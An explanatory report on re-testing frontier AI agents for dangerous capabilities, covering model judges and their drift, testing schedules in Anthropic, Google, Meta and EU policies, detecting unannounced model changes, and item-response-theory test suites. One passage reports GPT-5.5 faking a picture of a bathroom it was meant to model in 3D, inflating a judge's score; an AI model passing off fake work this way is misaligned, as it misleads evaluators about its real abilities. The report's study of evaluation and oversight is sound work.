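Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains why faster tests aren't enough. Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly and easily, so those tests no longer support a strong argument that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't show that the risk is high, because answering questions about biology is different from helping someone do the work. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but found that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

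More money can speed up some human work. GDPval's 1,980 comparisons come to 45 per occupation, so five graders per occupation would each have about nine hours of work. A developer with enough experts on call could finish the grading in a few days. Doubling the number of participants in a trial makes the answer more precise but doesn't shorten the trial, because each participant still needs eight weeks.

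| Evaluation | Human time in each round | Would more people finish it sooner? |
|---|---|---|
| PaperBench, graded by hand | About 600 hours, at 30 hours a paper | Yes |
| GDPval | About 2,000 hours | Yes |
| Remote Labor Index | About 137 hours | Yes |
| Laboratory trial with novices | About 22,600 hours | No, each participant needs eight weeks |

A rich developer could get a result every month by starting a new trial every month. But each result would describe a system at least two months old, and recruitment and analysis would add to the delay. Anthropic now plans to publish risk reports every three to six months, so a trial on Hong and colleagues' timetable would finish too late for at least one of them.

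AI systems can improve a good deal during a delay of several months. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, though the Center for AI Safety gives the later figure as 15.8%.

### What model judges get wrong

Model judges can remove the wait for human graders and most of the cost. Patwardhan and colleagues trained one for GDPval, and it agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, only five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. But it could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks. It was built on GPT-5, and it agreed with the experts less when grading strong OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts as the main method.

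The Center for AI Safety found a more serious problem. Its judge was an agent that opened the files in each project and decided whether a client would accept the work. The researchers adjusted the threshold so that the judge matched the human evaluators on four older models, which had a combined success rate of 3.3%, and then used it on two newer models.

| Model | Success rate, human evaluators | Success rate, model judge |
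|---|---|---|
| Four older models combined | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for choosing between them. But a safety decision often depends on whether a score has passed a fixed level. If that level were 10%, both new models would have triggered an alarm under the judge's scores but not under the human evaluators' scores.

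The errors grew because the newer models produced work that looked better than it was. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom it was supposed to model in 3D. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect it, and today's agents are poor at using that kind of software. In this case the judge overstated the model's ability, but a judge that failed to recognize an unfamiliar but correct solution would understate it and could hide a capability jump.

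Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, already uses model judges in place of experts for its own version of GDPval. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, another of its tests of office work uses panels of three models from different developers as judges, which reduces any bias a judge may have toward its own family of models. The company also assigns each rubric item permanently to one judge, so that two agents never get different marks on an item because different judges graded them.

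### When the judge changes

Starace and colleagues expect better judges to make PaperBench's scores more reliable over time. But replacing a judge can also change the score of an agent that hasn't changed. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the judges on three of its tests with GPT-5.6 Luna. Most models' scores on its overall index changed by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2's rose by 2.7. The same release updated the tasks and grading on another test, so the new judge may not account for all of the rise. A customer who saw only the two scores could have mistaken the rise for an improvement in the model.

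Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, gave the same research proposals to old and new versions of three open-weight LLM judges. The new version of Qwen was about a third of a standard deviation more lenient. The new version of Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score but still wrote a different, specific comment on each, so someone who read only the comments might not have noticed. If a company had used Mistral to select the best 30% of proposals, switching to the new version would have changed 59% of its selection.

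These faults need different remedies. When every score shifts by a similar amount, testers can correct for the shift. When the new judge ranks the outputs differently, testers have to grade the old outputs again, because no correction to the old scores will recover the new ranking. A judge that gives almost everything the same score is useless for that task. Zhang and Yang propose checking for all three faults with about 200 trial gradings before switching judges. The trial should use the same kind of work as the real test, because the new Mistral judge could still separate good work from bad in code reviews.

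### Re-grading the stored outputs

The company with the monthly updates can separate a change in its judge from a change in its agent if it keeps everything the reference checkpoint produced, including the files. Call those stored outputs *R* and the updated agent's outputs *U*. If *J* is the average score that a judge gives, the apparent change splits into two parts:

$$J_{new}(U) - J_{old}(R) = [J_{new}(U) - J_{new}(R)] + [J_{new}(R) - J_{old}(R)]$$

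The first bracket compares the two agents under the same judge, and the second compares the two judges on the same outputs. Suppose the old judge passed 50% of the stored outputs, and the new judge passes 55% of them and 58% of the June agent's outputs. Of the eight-point rise, five points come from the change of judge and three from the change of agent.

Re-grading requires no new rollouts. On PaperBench it would cost $1,320, and running the agent again would add $8,000. The company should also have the old judge grade some outputs twice, because a model judge can give the same work different marks.

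A provider can change a judge without telling anyone, so the company should repeat the check even when it hasn't switched judges. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested a monitor that does this continuously. It mixes old items with fixed human grades into the stream of new work and tracks the gap between the judge's grades and the human ones. Changes in the product can't affect the old items, so a change in the gap suggests that the judge has changed. When Li replaced the judge with another Gemini model, the monitor detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. A common alternative, running an ordinary significance test after every new item, raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed, because each test adds another chance of a false alarm.

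Li's experiments used chat answers and summaries, which are much cheaper to grade than long agent tasks. The product monitor was also designed to detect falls in quality, so a company worried about new abilities would have to monitor for rises. If the alarms for the judge and the product go off close together, Li's rule is to treat the judge as the cause. The company would need to fix the judge and grade the new work again before dismissing the product alarm.

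People have to grade some of the new work in every round to catch a problem like the one at the Center for AI Safety. Its judge had stayed the same and still matched the human evaluators on the older models, but it was wrong about the new ones, so re-grading old work would not have exposed the problem. If the company's experts need an hour for each output, checking 50 of the 500 would take 50 hours a month.

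## Testing on a schedule and testing after updates

Each round of testing takes money and expert time, so a developer needs a rule for when to test. In scheduled testing, the developer tests at fixed intervals, whether or not it knows the system has changed. In update-triggered testing, it tests when a defined change occurs, such as the addition of a tool, or when a measurement crosses a set threshold, such as a five-point rise on a proxy suite.

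Suppose the company with the monthly updates starts a two-week round of tests every quarter, including on 1 January and 1 April. If an update on 2 January causes a capability jump, however large, the company learns of it in mid-April, after a detection delay of about 15 weeks. If the same update goes out on 31 March, the delay is about two weeks.

A triggered test can remove the delay, because the company can test an update before releasing it. But this works only for the kinds of change that the company thought to list. If it listed only new weights and new tools, it will test January's training and March's browser, but not February's memory, April's scaffold or May's larger token budget. Without a scheduled test as well, a jump in capability from those three changes could go unnoticed for as long as the agent is in use. Similarly, a trigger based on a score can't detect an ability that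 the score doesn't measure.

The main rules in force require re-testing after certain changes, and some also require it on a schedule. They differ mostly in which changes require a re-test and which earlier version the developer has to compare the new one with.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* provides for two levels of testing. The chapter is part of a voluntary Code of Practice, which developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign to meet part of their duties under the EU's AI Act.

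Under Measure 1.2, signatories run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points throughout a model's life. Each developer chooses the trigger points and has to justify them in writing. It can define them by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute (the computing a model uses while it works on a task) or affordances (what a model's surroundings allow it to do, for instance through tools). A developer could therefore test on a schedule, after particular events or both. If test results, user reports or a serious incident suggest a problem, the developer has to test more widely or repeat the full risk assessment.

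Measure 7.6 sets out when a signatory must repeat the full assessment. When a signatory releases a model, it gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report, which explains why the risks are acceptable and lists foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The signatory must do a new full assessment and update the report once it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. Those grounds include a material change in what the model can do, a new use or integration, a serious incident or near miss, and signs that the earlier tests were inaccurate. If the signatory changes the model deliberately, it must finish the assessment before releasing the change. Otherwise it has "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the problem.

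Three of the company's five updates (further training, additional tools and more inference compute) match examples in the Code. The Code doesn't name the other two, the memory and the new scaffold, though either could count as a change in how the model fits into an AI system. Each update matters only if the change is material, and the developer makes the initial judgment about that.

The Code also binds providers of models, not companies that build agents around somebody else's model. If the company bought its model, the model's provider would have to respond to the new memory, but it may not know that the memory exists. Signatories have to monitor their models after release, partly to find out about such changes, but the Code lets them choose their methods, such as collecting user feedback or watching public forums.

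Measure 7.6 also requires a signatory to send an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months. It doesn't require an update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed since the last report, if the signatory will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed.

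The exception for unchanged models considerably weakens the six-month testing rule. Scheduled tests are useful mainly because they can catch changes that nobody noticed, but a developer that hasn't noticed a change is the one most likely to claim the exception. To justify claiming it, the developer would need a recent measurement, presumably from the lighter tests under Measure 1.2, so the strength of the rule depends on how good those tests are.

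The six-month rule applies only to a developer's most capable models, so older ones can also fall outside it. A better scaffold may still give an older model a dangerous ability, and then only the trigger for material changes would apply.

### Anthropic's reports every three to six months

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), no newer version appears to have followed by mid-November, when the latest dated entry on Anthropic's policy page was its August risk report.

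Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models as of a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. A model released the day after a coverage date might therefore not appear in a periodic report for about seven months.

Anthropic also publishes risk analyses outside its regular schedule. It does so when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. For a model used only inside the company, it publishes an analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. If Anthropic takes three months to determine this after the model gains the ability, the analysis can appear four months after the model gained it and still meet the deadline.

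Anthropic published its first report under this system in February 2026. The second came out on 14 August and ran to 186 pages, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In the second report, Anthropic disclosed that one of its safety classifiers had a gap in its coverage for eleven months. The gap had opened before the February report, but Anthropic didn't notice it then. Although this was a failure of safeguards rather than a new ability, it shows that a scheduled review can miss what the reviewers don't check.

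Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which had a coverage date of 15 July, dealt mainly with Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that two more internal models finished training between August and October. Both were too late for the August report, and the next periodic report isn't due until February 2027. Whether either model needed an off-cycle analysis depended on Anthropic's own view of how much riskier it was.

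Outside reviews take even longer. METR (2026) published a review of part of the February report on 8 May. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed on 5 November, 113 days after the coverage date of the August report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold for AI speeding up AI research.

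### The rule Anthropic gave up

Anthropic's original 2023 policy required testing every three months. One round finished three days late, and Anthropic (2026) says the extra days improved elicitation. Some of Anthropic's evaluations had also lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or make several attempts. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months because the shorter one had led its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing.

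Under the revised rule, Anthropic would carry out a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar work. Effective compute combines the amount of computing used in training with the efficiency of the training methods, so doubling both gives a fourfold increase.

Claude Opus 4.1 is an example of how the rule worked for a modest update. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May and Opus 4.1 on 5 August, 75 days later. Even if Anthropic fully assessed Opus 4 several weeks before releasing it, six months of improvements could not have built up by then, so the rule would have required a new comprehensive assessment only if effective compute had grown fourfold, which is a lot for such an update.

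The six-month part of the rule still limited how long a series of such updates could continue without a full assessment. If Anthropic had kept releasing one every 75 days, the third would have come 225 days after Opus 4 and needed the full assessment, however small each update was. In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced this rule with the periodic reports and off-cycle analyses.

### How Google and Meta decide

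Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) mainly ties testing to events rather than a schedule. Google carries out a full assessment (a "critical capability assessment") before it first releases a new frontier model. For later versions, it runs a lighter "material capability change assessment" on various checkpoints when a post-training run ends. This assessment considers information such as the model's size and origin, along with its general benchmark scores, and may include reduced versions of Google's tests for dangerous abilities. Google then carries out a full assessment if the new version is meaningfully more capable and the increase could undermine the earlier case for the model's safety.

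The comparison is with the last fully assessed checkpoint, so several small gains add up. But the usual trigger is the end of a training run, and giving an existing checkpoint a better scaffold doesn't involve one. Google tries to allow for this by testing models with the kind of scaffolds and inference compute it expects people to use later, so its protection against future scaffolds depends on how well it predicts them.

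Google also sets alert thresholds slightly below the ability levels it considers critical, so that it can tell when a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If AI progress speeds up, Google may test more often or move the alert thresholds, but it does not commit to a fixed interval between tests.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is more explicit about changes outside the model. Meta publishes a new preparedness report when it releases a model trained from scratch, or an update that uses substantially more computing than the total behind the last version with a report. It also publishes one when changes such as new tools, scaffolding or workflows materially increase dangerous abilities. These are only examples, so a memory that made the system much more capable would seem to qualify, although the list doesn't mention memory.

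Meta has a separate rule for trial releases, in which a small percentage of users get a new version early. If the version is reasonably likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than earlier releases, Meta makes a preliminary assessment before the trial starts.

| Rule | What prompts a check | What developers compare the new version with | Fixed interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Chosen trigger points, or a material change | The case made in the last Model Report | Six months, with exceptions |
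| Anthropic | A significantly more capable or riskier model | All models with a public risk analysis | Three to six months |
| Google | The end of a post-training run | The last fully assessed checkpoint | None for capability tests |
| Meta | Much more computing, or new tools, scaffolding or workflows | The last version with a published report | None for public releases |

### The circularity objection

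All of these rules call for a full assessment when a system has become materially more capable. The obvious objection is that a developer can't know this without testing. Its premises are:

1. The developer runs the full evaluation only if the system's capability has increased by a material amount.
2. It can find out whether capability has increased that much only by measuring it.
3. The full evaluation is the only measurement good enough to settle the question.

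The developer must therefore run the full evaluation to learn whether it is required. The trigger then saves nothing, and a developer that wants to save money will assume that no material increase has occurred.

Premise 2 is false for some triggers. The company knows without testing that it has added a browser or raised the token limit tenfold, so it can write the rule as "test after any new tool", without mentioning capability. Such a rule leads to many unnecessary tests, since many scaffold changes have little or no effect.

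Most replies are objections to premise 3. A cheap automated test only has to raise enough suspicion to justify the full evaluation, so it doesn't have to measure the system's ability accurately. A false alarm costs the company one unnecessary full evaluation, so the company can set a low threshold for triggering one. Google's change assessments and the lighter tests in the EU Code both work this way.

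Meta's cybersecurity tests give a worked example. Meta starts with simple hacking challenges and moves on to realistic attacks on whole networks only if the model solves at least 75% of the simple ones in some category, counting a challenge as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. If a model solves each challenge with probability *p* on a single attempt, its chance of at least one success in ten is

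$$1 - (1 - p)^{10}$$

This reaches 75% when *p* is about 13%. So if the challenges are equally hard, a model that fails six out of seven attempts will already trigger the harder tests. This makes the trigger sensitive at a fairly low cost, provided that skill at simple challenges develops no later than skill at real attacks. A later section examines the evidence on whether small suites make good triggers in general.

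The reply is weaker once models get nearly everything right on the cheap tests, because those tests can then show little further improvement. In August, ai.rud.is noted that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had reached this point, and that the company had become less confident in its low rating for that risk.

Even a long study can also fail to show whether a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the rate of AI progress. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and estimated that benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, The Indian Express reported. The margin of error ran from 1.5 to 2.8, a range that includes a doubling. This threshold concerns a trend across many models, which is harder to measure than a single agent's score, but any trigger set at an exact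 value has some version of this problem.

Wording such as "reasonable grounds to believe" gives developers an incentive to test less, because they will then have fewer grounds. The EU Code limits this incentive by also requiring lighter tests and by making developers explain their choice of trigger points to the AI Office, so a developer that chose only insensitive tests would at least have to defend them.

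### Small updates that add up

Suppose the company runs the full evaluation whenever an update raises the agent's score on a proxy suite by at least five points over the previous update. The agent starts at 50%, and every monthly update adds 1.5 points.

| Update | Score | Rise since previous version | Rise since reference checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.5% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 53.0% | 1.5 | 3.0 |
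| 3 | 54.5% | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 56.0% | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| 12 | 68.0% | 1.5 | 18.0 |

Compared with the previous version, no update ever sets off the trigger. After a year the agent has gained 18 points and the company has never re-run the full evaluation. If it compares each version with the reference checkpoint instead, the fourth update sets off the trigger. (These are true scores. Measured scores would vary from run to run, so the alarm might sound an update or two early or late.)

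The company should replace the frozen reference copy only after a full evaluation, because until then it doesn't know what the new copy can do. If it replaces the reference after every light test, it goes back to comparing neighbouring versions.

Anthropic's rule for off-cycle analyses is open to this kind of drift. The rule compares a new model with all models whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed, and an analysis in a system card (the document that accompanies a model's release) is enough. If every small release has a system card with some risk analysis, each new model is in effect compared only with the latest one, and none may ever be "significantly more capable". The public would still have an analysis of every step, and the periodic reports would still appear, so much less would go unseen than in the company's case. But a series of short analyses could replace a thorough one.

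If the agent starts close to a dangerous level, the company needs an alarm at a fixed score, as in Google's alert thresholds, as well as a frozen reference. Suppose the company would need stronger safeguards at 60%, and its reference checkpoint scored 57%. Three updates of 1.5 points each would bring the agent to 61.5%, past the dangerous level, but the total rise of 4.5 points would be too small to set off the trigger. An alarm at 58% would sound after the first update, when the agent scored 58.5%. A single large update could skip past both 58% and 60%, so the company should test each update before releasing it.

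The EU Code requires a safety margin for a similar reason. When signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must allow for capability improvements after the assessment. The company's margin should be at least as large as the biggest capability increase that would not trigger a re-test.

### When memory changes every day

An agent with a memory may write new notes after every job, so it can change from one day to the next. If each note counts as an update, the company has to test constantly, but if none do, the agent can change for a year without triggering a test. When Ouyang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a memory, they measured a gain that would have set off a five-point trigger.

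A company can treat changes to an agent's memory system separately from changes to the notes it holds. A change to how the agent stores or finds notes is an ordinary update with a known date that can prompt a test. The notes themselves change gradually, so the company can copy them on a schedule and test the agent with each copy. Running the same agent with an empty memory shows how much of its score comes from the notes.

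The company could also run a light test after every 1,000 new notes. If the agent saves 40 notes a day, that means a test every 25 days, and more often when the agent is busier. But a single note with a working method for getting past a login page could add more to the agent's capabilities than a thousand notes on customers' preferred date formats. An automated search for notes on sensitive subjects would help, though it could miss a harmless-looking note that turned out to be useful.

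A stricter option is for the agent to save new notes to a separate store instead of using them immediately. Each month, the company would test a copy of the agent with the new notes before adding them to the live agent. The agent would then change through monthly updates rather than continuously, and the company could hold back these updates like any others. The drawback for customers is slower learning, because the agent could repeat a mistake for weeks after noting how to avoid it.

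An agent that keeps a separate memory for each of 300 customers could become 300 slightly different systems, and the company could afford to test only a sample. It would do better to choose the systems with the largest memories and those used in sensitive fields such as security research than to pick at random, because it is looking for the most capable version.

### Changes that nobody announces

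Testing after updates works only if the tester knows about them. Outside researchers usually reach the system over the internet under a fixed product name, and the developer can replace the model, rewrite its instructions or change its computing limits without changing that name. Earlier test scores may then describe a system that is no longer in use.

Outside testers can use a few cheap queries to check whether a model has changed. They choose short questions that the model answers differently from one try to the next, because a small change in the model is more likely to affect those than questions it always answers the same way. They record how often each answer comes up, then ask the same questions again later and compare.

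For example, suppose long observation shows that a model answers "yes" to a certain question half the time. In 50 fresh queries, the tester expects 25 yeses, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. If the developer has switched to a model that says yes 80% of the time, the tester will see about 40, more than four standard deviations above the expected number. An alarm set at three standard deviations would catch this switch more than nine times in ten. At 200 tokens a query and $15 per million tokens, the check costs 15 cents.

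Detecting smaller changes takes more queries or more questions. If the new model says yes 55% of the time, the expected count in 50 queries is 27.5 yeses, and a test of that size will almost never reveal the difference. Frequent checking also produces more false alarms. With the alarm set at three standard deviations, a tester who checked once a day would get about one false alarm a year from a model that hadn't changed.

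Some services also report the probability the model gave each possible next word. This makes the check far more sensitive, because a change in the weights usually shifts those probabilities slightly even when the answer stays the same. A handful of queries may be enough. The tester first has to measure how much the probabilities normally vary, since differences in the provider's hardware and software can shift them too.

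A change in the answers is a reason to test again, but it doesn't show that the system has become more capable. The provider might only have changed the tone of the system's replies. It can also add a tool or train the model on virology while barely changing the answers to these questions. And if it tries a new version on a small percentage of users, as Meta sometimes does, the tester's account may still get the old one.

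By the time the check reveals a change, the old version is usually no longer available to the outside tester. Without a frozen copy, the tester can't run both versions in the same scaffold with the same budget. The tester can only compare the new version's results with the saved transcripts and scores from the first test, so it helps to keep those in full.

Developers could remove most of this uncertainty by giving testers a version number and a date for each change. Measure 3.5 of the EU Code requires developers to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It also forbids developers from training on the evaluators' tests without permission, but it doesn't require them to tell evaluators when a version changes.

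Evaluators who work inside a developer can learn of changes directly. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with its researchers. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described embedded outside evaluators as a separate commitment. The public may still see little of what such evaluators find. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that publishing it could help other developers speed up.

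### Assuming that the threshold is crossed

A developer can avoid much of this by treating the system as dangerous, applying the safeguards that a positive result would require, and skipping or postponing the test.

Meta does this for a limited period. If a model does well enough on the simple hacking challenges, Meta provisionally rates it "high" risk and won't deploy it before running the harder tests. This removes the usual advantage of delaying the tests.

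Anthropic took a similar approach in February 2026. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and depended too much on subjective judgment. Its policy required a report on the risk of sabotage only for models past the threshold, but Anthropic published one for Opus 4.6 because it had already promised one for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

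Whether this saves money depends on how likely the test is to clear the system. Suppose a year of testing costs *C*, the safeguards would cost *S* a year, and the chance that the tests show they are unnecessary is *q*. Testing saves *qS* on average, so on cost alone it is worthwhile only if

$$C < q\,S$$

Monthly testing on three-hour tasks came to about $367,000 a year at GPT-6 Astra's prices. If stronger safeguards would cost the company $500,000 a year in staff and lost business, and the company thinks the tests have a 90% chance of clearing the agent, testing saves $450,000 a year on average and is worth doing. At a 50% chance, it saves $250,000, which is less than the tests cost, so the company would do better to skip them and adopt the safeguards. As an agent gets closer to a threshold, the tests become less likely to clear it, so testing to rule the threshold out becomes less worthwhile.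 The results also become harder to interpret.

The calculation leaves out what else the company might learn from the tests. A company that skips them doesn't know how far past the threshold its agent has gone, or whether the agent is approaching the next one, where the same safeguards might not be enough. A company that skips the tests also needs to have safeguards ready. If the only adequate response is to withdraw the agent, *S* is the whole value of the product, and few companies would give that up on a guess that the agent has crossed the threshold.

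Anthropic has since gone further and based a decision on models that don't exist yet. In a filing of 10 November 2026, it said it had met its threshold for automated research, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not appear to meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the research is heading.

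Anthropic had good reason not to wait for test results. In a filing eight days earlier, it had acknowledged that it had previously identified a significant acceleration in its development only afterwards. But outsiders can't repeat a forecast as they could a test. Anthropic doesn't specify in the filing which future models it means or when it expects them, and METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen.

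## Small test suites chosen with item response theory

A developer that uses a cheap test to decide when to run the full evaluation has to choose which tasks go in the cheap test. If the company with 500 tasks picked 50 at random, the sample would probably include some that every version of its agent solves and some that every version fails, and running those again adds little. Item response theory (IRT) is a statistical method for finding the tasks that separate one version from another. Designers of exams such as the SAT use it for human test-takers, and AI researchers now use it to build proxy suites.

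### Difficulty, discrimination and ability

IRT puts test takers and questions on the same scale. Each test taker has an ability, θ (here unrelated to a model's weights), and each question has a difficulty, *b*. In the one-parameter model, or Rasch model, the probability of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the two:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

A test taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance is 73% when ability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% when it is two units above, and 27% when it is one unit below.

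The two-parameter model adds a discrimination, *a*, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

If *a* is 2, a system one unit above a question's difficulty has an 88% chance of answering correctly, compared with 73% when *a* is 1. If *a* is 0.5, the chance is only 62%, and the question separates strong systems from weak ones less well. Low discrimination can be a sign of a faulty question. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, found that many such questions had the wrong answer marked as correct.

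To estimate these numbers, testers need a record of which earlier systems solved which questions. A program searches for the difficulties, discriminations and abilities that make this record most probable. Testers can then hold the questions' difficulties and discriminations fixed and estimate a new system's ability from a handful of answers. Some versions give each system several abilities, such as one for coding and one for web browsing, and each question can require a different mix of them.

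Fisher information measures how much a question adds to the estimate of a given ability. In the two-parameter model it is

$$I(\theta) = a^2\,P\,(1 - P)$$

The product *P*(1 − *P*) is highest, at 0.25, when the system has an even chance of answering correctly. At a 99% chance it is only about 0.01, and the answer tells the tester little because it was almost certain beforehand. Information also grows with the square of the discrimination *a*, so doubling *a* quadruples the peak information.

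### Three questions by hand

For example, a tester might have an easy question (*a* = 1, *b* = −1), a medium one (*a* = 2, *b* = 0) and a hard one (*a* = 1, *b* = 1). The tester knows nothing about the system yet, so the initial estimate of its ability is 0. At that ability, the medium question provides 1.00 units of information and the other two provide 0.20 each, so the tester starts with the medium one.

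Suppose the system solves the first question. An infinitely high ability would best fit that one correct answer, so the tester combines the answer with an assumption that most abilities lie near 0. The estimate then rises to about 0.5. At that ability, the hard question provides 0.24 units of information and the easy one 0.15, so the tester gives the hard one next. The system fails it, then solves the easy one.

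Now that the tester has seen both successes and a failure, they can drop the starting assumption and find the ability that makes these three results most likely. The last column is the product of the three before it.

| Ability | Solves easy | Solves medium | Fails hard | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

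A finer search puts the peak at about 0.8. A system that solved the easy and hard questions but failed the medium one would also score two out of three, but its estimate would be exactly 0. The medium question counts double because it has twice the discrimination of the others.

Three questions are far too few because they leave the ability estimate uncertain by about one unit in either direction. This uncertainty is roughly one divided by the square root of the questions' total information.

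### Fixed anchor questions

In *tinyBenchmarks*, Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) used IRT to shrink MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from about 14,000 questions to 100. They fitted a two-parameter model to the results of about 300 language models and sorted the questions into 100 groups with similar difficulty and discrimination. From each group they kept the question nearest the centre, called an anchor. They weighted each anchor by the size of its group, so one that represents 280 questions carries 2% of the weight. For models newer than those used in the fitting, the estimated scores were on average within about two percentage points of the true scores.

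Polo and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which grouped questions if the same models had answered them correctly. This can fail when the pattern is a coincidence, for example with a model that specializes in one field.

The weighted average uses only the answers to the anchors. A second estimate uses the IRT model to fill in the questions that nobody ran. If the full test has *N* questions and the testers ran the set *S*, the estimated score is

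$$\hat{s} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{i \in S} y_i + \sum_{i \notin S} P_i(\hat\theta)\right)$$

where *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the second sum adds up the predicted chances on the rest. Suppose the company runs 50 of its 500 tasks and the agent solves 30. If the fitted model predicts an average success rate of 52% on the other 450, the estimate is (30 + 234) / 500, or 52.8%. The raw score on the small suite was 60%, but that suite may have been easier than the whole.

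Here 90% of the task results behind the estimate are predicted, so an error in the IRT model directly affects the score. Polo and colleagues therefore mix the two estimates, giving more weight to the anchors when the model's predictions look unreliable. Bean, Seedat and colleagues (2025) found in *Scales++* that the filled-in estimate alone was off by 6 to 8 points on a set of six benchmarks, while the mixture was off by 2.5 to 3.5.

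For two agent benchmarks where the fitted model covers only some of the tasks, *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) fits a curve that converts an agent's ability directly into a score on the whole benchmark.

### Choosing each question after the last answer

The three-question example was a small adaptive test, in which each answer determines the next question. Hofmann and colleagues applied the same procedure to language models during training. They fitted a two-parameter item response model for each of six benchmarks, using results from 102 language models. They then tested six other language models, using between 61 and 94 saved versions of each.

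A model in training changes a great deal, so it is a reasonable stand-in for an adapting system. In a simulated training run on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the most informative questions were very easy at the start and very hard by the end, so no fixed suite of 100 questions could suit both stages. On MMLU, adaptive testing gave steadier and more meaningful results than randomly chosen questions while using a fiftieth as many. When adaptive testing and *tinyBenchmarks* each used 100 questions, the adaptive results fluctuated about a fifth as much from one saved version of the model to the next.

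Adaptive testing is awkward for agents because nobody can choose the next task until the agent finishes the current one. If each task takes three hours, 50 in a row take more than six days, whereas a company with enough machines can run a fixed suite of 50 in an afternoon. Choosing tasks in batches would shorten the wait but make the result less precise. The old and new versions of an agent would also attempt different tasks, so the company couldn't see which ones the update had fixed.

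Testers can skip some of the steps if they start with a better guess of an agent's ability. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) treats that ability as the sum of two parts, one for the agent's model and one for its scaffold. When a model and a scaffold have each been tested before, but not together, testers can add the two parts to estimate the agent's ability before running any tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, this estimate was as accurate as one from about ten randomly chosen tasks.

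*Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) reports that selecting tasks purely for information tends to favor tasks that are too hard and too similar, which makes the estimate of the full score worse. It proposes sorting tasks into bands of difficulty and taking the most informative ones from each band.

### When few systems have taken the test

Few testers have results from 300 earlier models, especially on a new or private benchmark. Bean and colleagues instead choose questions by analyzing the questions themselves, without using past answers. The language model GPT-4o rates each question from 0 to 5 on 16 demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of social science. A program then groups questions with similar ratings and picks one from each group. To estimate the full score, it combines the tested model's weighted results on these questions with predictions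 of how the model's success falls as each demand rises.

The six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard have 28,659 questions in all. With about 71 of them, Bean and colleagues' method had an average error of 3.2 points, compared with 4.2 for random selection and 3.5 for the *tinyBenchmarks* mixture. Bean and colleagues also tried Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions for which they had no public record of individual answers, but they had only six models to test. With 1% of the questions, the error was 3.5 points, compared with 5.3 for random selection. With 2%, the errors were closer, at 2.9 and 3.2 points.

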